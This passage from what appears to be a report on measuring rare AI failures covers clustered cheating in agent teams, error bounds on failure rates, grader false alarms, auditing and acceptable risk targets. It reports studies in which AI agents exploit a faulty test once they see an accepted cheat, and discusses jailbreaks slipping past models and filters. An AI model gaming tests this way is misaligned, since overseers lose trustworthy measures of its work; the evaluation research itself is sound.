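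Vaid's percentages may not apply to other models or tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. On the second problem in the network experiment, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

### The same average with larger incidents

Vaid's figures can show how much clustering matters. Suppose an accepted cheat appears in the records of 10% of teams, each with 16 agents. In those teams each agent has a 94% chance of cheating, and in the others a 4% chance. The average is 0.1 × 94% + 0.9 × 4% = 13%. Compare this with teams in which every agent independently has a 13% chance of cheating:

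| | Independent agents | Clustered cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of agents that cheat | 13% | 13% |
| Chance that nobody in a team cheats | 11% | 47% |
| Chance that at least 12 of 16 cheat | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 10 |

Clustering makes a large incident about four million times as likely, but it makes a test of a single team more likely to find nothing. It also makes a test of many agents less precise. If we apply Kaur's correction for related prompts to agents in the same team, testing 1,000 teams of 16 agents measures the average failure rate about as precisely as testing 1,500 independent agents, rather than 16,000.

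When agents share work, testers should therefore count failures per team as well as per agent, and report how often many agents fail together. They also need to test agents in teams, since Vaid would have found the 7% rate but missed the 94% by testing them alone. Vaid recommends letting agents in evaluations see each other's graded work.

The size of an incident also depends on how quickly someone intervenes. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. In the team experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed that it had. Vaid therefore suggests that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

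## Putting error bounds on the rate and having it checked

A forecast of two failures per 100,000 turns is little use to a regulator or customer who can't tell whether the true rate might be ten times higher. The developer has to report how wrong the estimate could be, and someone outside the company needs a way to check it.

### Combining the errors

In the earlier worked conversion, one turn in 10,000 is an attack and a fifth of attacks succeed, which gives 2.0 failures per 100,000 turns from attacks. Suppose the analyst got these figures from 100 attacks in a million logged turns and 80 successes in 400 red-team attempts. The table gives a 95% range for each source of error as a factor, so a factor of 2 means the range runs from half the estimate to double it. The first two factors follow from the counts, and the other three are invented.

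| Source of error | Factor | Do more samples reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns that are attacks | 1.2 | Yes |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 1.2 | Yes |
| Simulator that differs from the real product | 1.5 | No |
| Grader's mistakes | 2 | Only if people check more of its decisions |
| Drift in what users and attackers do | 2.5 | No |

If the errors are independent, the analyst can combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms:

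> combined factor = exp √[(ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2.5)²] ≈ 3.5

The range is then 0.6 to 6.9 failures per 100,000 turns. Sampling error alone, which the first two rows cover, would give a range of 1.5 to 2.6. Unlimited sampling would eliminate that error but reduce the combined factor only from 3.5 to 3.4.

The errors may not be independent. For example, a new jailbreak could increase the number of attacks, succeed more often than the old ones and produce answers that the grader doesn't recognise as failures. If all five errors made the estimate too low, their factors would multiply to 10.8, and the true rate could be as high as 22 per 100,000.

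The last three factors can't be calculated from a formula, so the best guide is how far earlier forecasts missed. Five of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two. A range from half to double each forecast would therefore have contained 15 of the 20 real rates, whereas a 95% range should contain about 19. Even a range based on past misses doesn't allow for a stratum that nobody has thought of.

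When the total comes from several strata, it is easier to combine the errors by simulation. The analyst draws every input at random from its range, calculates the total, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a version of this method to estimate how often reviewers of the same scientific paper make similar points, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Each of 10,000 rounds resamples the 82 papers, to allow for differences between them, and redraws the grader's error rates. Those error rates come from only 164 pairs labelled by people, and the method assumes they hold for all 65,704 pairs.

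### When most flags are false

When failures are rare, the grader's error can be larger than the failure rate. Suppose one turn in 100,000 is a failure, and the grader detects 80% of failures but flags one acceptable turn in 10,000. In a million turns, the grader flags 8 of the 10 failures and about 100 acceptable turns. About 93% of the flags are false, and the flag rate is nearly 11 times the true failure rate.

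*HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates tools for finding invented citations, notes that when failures are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. Here the ratio is 8,000, but it would have to be about 100,000 for half the flags to be correct.

If both error rates are known, the correction used earlier for the share of attacks also recovers the true failure rate:

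> corrected rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)
>
> = (0.000108 − 0.0001) / (0.8 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.00001

But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the analyst overestimates the false-alarm rate by 10%, as 11 per 100,000 instead of 10, the corrected failure rate is −0.25 per 100,000. If the analyst underestimates it by 10%, the corrected rate is 2.25 per 100,000. So a 10% error in the false-alarm rate can make the corrected rate indistinguishable from zero.

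Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Written for failures, it is the square root of

> [*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *R*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*a* + *R*² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*b*] / (*d* − *f*)²

Here *F* is the flag rate over *n* graded turns, and *R* is the corrected failure rate. The false-alarm rate *f* comes from *a* turns that people judged acceptable, and the detection rate *d* comes from *b* turns that people judged to be failures.

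With a million graded turns, 100,000 acceptable turns and 100 failures, the standard error in the example is 4.2 per 100,000, about four times the true rate. Grading an unlimited number of turns would lower it only to 4.0. To reduce it to half the true rate, people would have to label more than six million acceptable turns. The formula is far more practical for common events. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the grader marks 30% of answers correct, about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

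Having people read the flagged turns takes much less work, and the estimate then no longer depends on the false-alarm rate. They would find 8 real failures among the 108 flags, and dividing 8 by the 80% detection rate gives 10 failures per million turns. Chance variation in the count of 8 gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 per million.

### Failures that the grader misses

Reading the flagged turns doesn't reveal how many failures the grader missed. Social media companies have the same problem, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report error rates for automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes checking a random sample of unflagged content, which is also the remedy for missed attacks. In the example above, the unflagged turns contain only two failures per million, so a person would have to read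 about half a million to find one.

Developers can instead test the grader on failures they write themselves. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, wrote 570 serious failures to test 21 graders. The final versions of the graders caught all of them. However, the grader with the smallest test set had only 12 cases, so its detection rate could be as low as 73.5%. The researchers also discarded borderline cases, and a grader will probably miss more of the ambiguous failures that occur in real use.

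A grader that flags nothing may be missing every failure, and no correction can recover the true failure rate from a flag rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

The language model behind the check had detected many of the problems. It wrote notes about possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of the 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation, it scored 113 under "brand voice", because its instructions had no suitable category. The automated check did not use these scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Planting known failures in the traffic would have exposed both the missing category and the unused scores.

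### Reducing false alarms

Before MagicSchool improved its graders, they flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model disagreed with 94% of the flags. Rohlfs and colleagues then changed the instructions to flag only clear, serious failures, chose the best model for each grader, and ran many of the graders several times on each response, counting a failure only if every run flagged it. On a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43.

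These results probably overstate the improvement in real use, because the team chose the final settings partly by how few flags they produced on the same benchmark. Requiring agreement can also lower the detection rate. If each run independently catches 80% of real failures, all three will catch only 51% of them. Repetition also doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time. Developers therefore need to measure the detection rate again after any such change.

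Evaluators should also remeasure the grader's error rates for each new model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if failures become more or less common, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that these rates can differ greatly depending on which model is being graded. On biology questions, one grader's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Using the grader's error rates on one model to correct the results for both could make the worse model look better, with a misleadingly confident interval.

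For rare failures, a much smaller difference is enough to distort the estimate. Suppose a new model writes longer answers, which raise the false-alarm rate from 10 to 12 per 100,000. If the developer still corrects for false alarms using the old rate, the estimated failure rate rises from 1.0 to 3.5 per 100,000, although the true rate has not changed.

### What a rate statement should contain

Someone outside the company can check a rate only if the developer specifies exactly what it covers. Using the numbers from the first example, a complete statement might read:

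> Deliberate attacks on Model X will get usable instructions for fraud in an estimated 2.0 of every 100,000 assistant turns. The estimate covers adults using the consumer app from January to March 2027. It excludes business customers and conversations with attachments, which make up 30% of turns. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.6 from sampling error alone, and 0.6 to 6.9 including errors in the simulator, the grader and the traffic forecast. Grading guide 3 defines a failure. The estimate lapses if the model or its safeguards change, if more than 2% of turns use a new tool, or if attacks exceed one turn in 5,000. The developer will apply the same grader to real traffic and publish the result by 30 April 2027.

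The statement names the grading guide because the measured rate depends on what counts as a failure. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted a false claim and checked whether graders flagged answers that repeated it. Some graders also flagged answers that had avoided the claim. The researchers reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none were actually false alarms. In 22, the grader had correctly found a different error. Such a flag would be a false alarm if only repeating the planted claim counted as a failure, but correct if any error did.

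The grading model also has to stay the same. At MagicSchool, the supplier upgraded the model behind one grader, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team spent time establishing that only the measurement had changed. A developer who has to replace a grader can run the old and new ones on the same responses and publish both rates.

The upper end of the range matters most for safety decisions. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020), for example, defines an upper bound that has at least a 97.5% probability of exceeding the true share of rule-breaking posts. But a developer could make a forecast almost impossible to disprove by giving a very wide range, so reviewers should consider both how often the developer's past ranges contained the real rate and how wide those ranges were.

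### Who holds the data

Outsiders can check aviation's estimates more easily because a publicly funded laboratory built the encounter models from government radar data and published the probability tables. The *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* explains that a research panel drawn from eight US federal agencies has funded the work since 2015. The models must use real flight data and represent suitable periods of time. However, the laboratory had not released technical descriptions of its models for air-ambulance helicopters or for traffic around airports.

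The company that wants to release a language model usually holds the only good data on how people use it. There are three main ways to let outsiders check the company's estimates.

An auditor could draw a random sample of conversations, grade them and compare the result with the developer's. Similarly, under the European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers keep confidential technical documents but must open them for inspection, according to guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Conversations contain more personal information than engineering documents do, so a developer might instead run the auditor's software on its own computers and release only the counts. The auditor then couldn't read the conversations to catch grading mistakes. A developer could also remove awkward conversations before the auditor draws the sample, so the auditor should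 first compare the number of turns available with the number the product served.

A developer could publish a table of how many turns each stratum contains, how many it tested and how many failures people confirmed. This resembles aviation's practice of publishing probabilities instead of individual flight paths. But removing small groups to protect privacy also removes rare attacks, and a developer could hide a problem by merging strata. If 10,000 turns with a 1% failure rate are merged with 990,000 turns with no failures, the table shows a rate of one failure in 10,000 turns. Agreeing on the strata before the test would prevent such merging, though outsiders still couldn't check the labels.

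Anyone can run a model on a public collection of conversations such as WildChat. OpenAI used about 100,000 WildChat conversations to estimate failure rates as low as 0.001%, or one failure in the sample. The 95% interval for one observed failure runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. Developers could also train their models on the public conversations, which would lower the measured failure rate more than the rate in real use. An independent body could prevent this by keeping some conversations secret and replacing them regularly.

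Auditors could combine these approaches by running the same model and grader on the shared conversations and on a sample of private ones. If the failure rate on private conversations is usually three times the rate on shared ones, outsiders can roughly adjust later results from shared conversations. Auditors would need to repeat the comparison for each developer, since people use different products differently.

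### What rate would be acceptable

Before assessing a particular system, aviation regulators set a *target level of safety*, the highest accident rate they will accept. Eurocontrol judged the SA01 fault in TCAS against a limit of one catastrophic equipment failure per billion flight hours. Limits like this are strict partly because an aircraft can fail in many ways. If regulators accept one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours from all equipment failures together, and allow for 100 kinds of failure, each kind can cause only one per billion hours.

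Limiting how often accidents happen does not limit how many people they kill. Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes* reports that, according to ICAO, the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures between 2024 and 2025. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because a single accident killed 260 people. Failures of AI agents can also cluster, so their targets should limit the size of incidents as well as their frequency.

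The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, in force in late 2026, require manufacturers to set their own safety criteria and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accident data, as an example of an acceptable rate, but lets manufacturers use other measures. At 25 miles per hour, the footnote's rate equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock give for US roads.

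The JRC's voluntary guidance describes a method much like aviation's. Manufacturers simulate dangerous situations, weight each one by how often it occurs, and compare the total remaining risk with the limit. With road testing alone, showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million hours without a death, by the 3/*n* bound. The rules originally limited each type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and a fleet of that size running day and night would need 2.3 years to complete those hours.

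The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for unlimited numbers of self-parking vehicles but left the 10⁻⁷ figure unchanged. While the rules were in draft, the ETSC, a European road-safety group, had argued that driverless vehicles should have to be safer than current traffic and that the criteria should cover serious injuries as well as deaths. The JRC also notes that the figure does not account for how safely competent, careful people drive, although the rules require manufacturers to consider this where data exist.

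The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their moderation errors but sets no maximum rate. For a language model, a regulator would also have to decide whether to limit failures per turn or in total. At a billion turns a day, a limit of one serious incident a year means one in 365 billion turns. Showing by testing that a model meets this limit would take about 1.1 trillion turns without a failure.

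The JRC describes a way to support such low rates by dividing the target among faults that must occur together and testing each separately. Suppose a harmful answer reaches a user only if the model complies, which happens once in 10,000 attacks, and a separate filter misses the answer, which happens once in 1,000. If the two are independent, one attack in 10 million succeeds. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get the answer past the filter. If the filter misses one in ten of the harmful answers the model gives, one attack in 100,000 succeeds, a hundred times as many. The developer therefore has to test the filter on answers from attacks that got past the model, rather than on a general collection of harmful text.
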